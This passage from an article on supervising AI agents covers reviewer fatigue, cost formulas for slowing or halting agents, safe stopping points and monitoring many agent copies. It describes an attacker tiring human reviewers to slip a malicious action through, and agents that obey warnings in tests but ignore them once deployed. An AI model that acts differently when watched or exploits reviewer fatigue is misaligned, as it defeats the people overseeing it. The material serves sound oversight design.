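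Fatigue can't easily explain that result, because there were fewer requests. Perhaps people who have written their own rules trust whatever the rules let through. The comparison is also uneven, because users saw requests only for actions they had already chosen to review.

Turan modelled a reviewer who tires, making no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becoming 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending the reviewer all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% and letting the rest run automatically reduced that to 42%. Both figures are high because the actions were deliberately hard to judge.

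The result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, and nobody has yet measured the real rate for people reviewing agents. But the direction of the result is plausible. Each request to a person leaves them less attention for the next, so a false alarm does more harm than the interruption alone, and the formula leaves out this added harm.

An attacker could tire a reviewer on purpose. In Turan's model, the attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. If the monitor refers 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. If the monitor refers 26%, the attack still works, but it starts to succeed only after about 100.

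In the example with two monitors, the company could have people review only the runs that both flagged. Reviewers would then see 121 runs out of 100,000 instead of 2,088, and two-thirds of those 121 would be harmful. Software would slow the other flagged runs automatically. Mixing in a few known dangerous cases might also help the company notice when reviewers stop paying attention.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions through without review but also interrupt agents more often. Some may be supervising the run as a whole instead of checking each step, which is closer to a race director's job than a marshal's.

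### Stopping at a safe point

An agent is easier to pause than a racing car, but a pause at the wrong moment can leave a task half done, as with MI9's trading agent. If an agent has paid an invoice but not recorded the payment, whoever resumes the task may pay again.

Some of the agent's work may also continue after the halt. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, note that when someone interrupts an agent, output already waiting to go out can still take effect. Their system, RETIRE, handles an interruption in this order:

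1. It withdraws the old run's permission to publish output or change the current state.
2. It limits how long the remaining work can continue.
3. It identifies which finished work the new run can safely reuse.

In a replay of recorded interruptions to programming agents, RETIRE let no outdated output through. But it can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so a halt should also produce a list of calls that have taken effect outside the system.

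An agent's latest saved state may be the wrong place to restart. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. A tool call then fails. Restarting from the latest save would bring back the failed edit, and starting from scratch would repeat the approved work, so the agent should return to the approved version if the approval still applies. Repeating a tool call that only reads a file is usually safe, but repeating one that may already have changed an external system can duplicate the change.

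An agent that resumes with new instructions may not follow them fully. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models as web-browsing agents, interrupting them to add to a request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Even capable models often carried on with outdated assumptions. A person who pauses an agent to correct it should therefore check its next few actions before letting it run unattended.

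Developers can make halts cheaper by marking safe stopping points in advance, such as after a payment and its record are both complete. Suppose that waiting for the next one reduces the cost of a halt from 200 to 50, but that the agent can do some damage in the meantime, so r falls from 0.99 to 0.9. The expected cost is then:

> 50 + p × (1 − 0.9) × 10,000 = 50 + 1,000p

This delayed halt has a lower expected loss than a slowdown when p is above 1.5%, and a lower expected loss than an immediate halt when p is below about 17%. A single flag, which implies a 4.3% chance of harm, would now be enough to stop the agent at the next safe point. With two flags, the monitor should stop it immediately, even though that leaves work unfinished. Better stopping points therefore let a monitor halt an agent on weaker evidence.

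### Where racing is a poor guide

Each car in a Formula 1 race has its own driver, but copies of one AI agent share its flaws, so halting only the copy that misbehaved may leave the rest about to do the same thing.

But slowing every copy after one flag would be wasteful, and an attacker could exploit it, much as Renault exploited the safety car. A monitor could instead count flags across all the copies. With the error rates above, it should flag about 21 of every 1,000 runs. A rise to 40 would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest a common cause. That cause might be harmless, such as a software update that triggers false flags, so slowing all the copies while someone investigates would be a reasonable first response.

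Hidden harm creates a different problem, because a company can measure its monitor's catch rate only on harmful runs that somebody has discovered. Suppose the monitor in the example really catches 45% of harmful runs, not 90%. A flagged run would then have a 2.2% chance of being harmful, which still calls for a slowdown. The risk in an unflagged run would rise from 0.01% to 0.06%, enough to justify a warning. Overestimating the monitor therefore distorts decisions about unflagged runs more than decisions about flagged ones.

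An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching. Racing drivers do this to some extent, as when they exploited the loophole in the virtual safety car's average speed limit, but they always know that officials can see them. An agent might follow every warning in a test but ignore the same warnings once deployed. The values of p and r measured in tests would then be too optimistic, and the monitor would choose responses that were too mild.

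Developers can reduce this risk by estimating the values from real sessions, as Anthropic did when it compared manual approval with auto mode, and by blocking dangerous actions instead of only warning about them.
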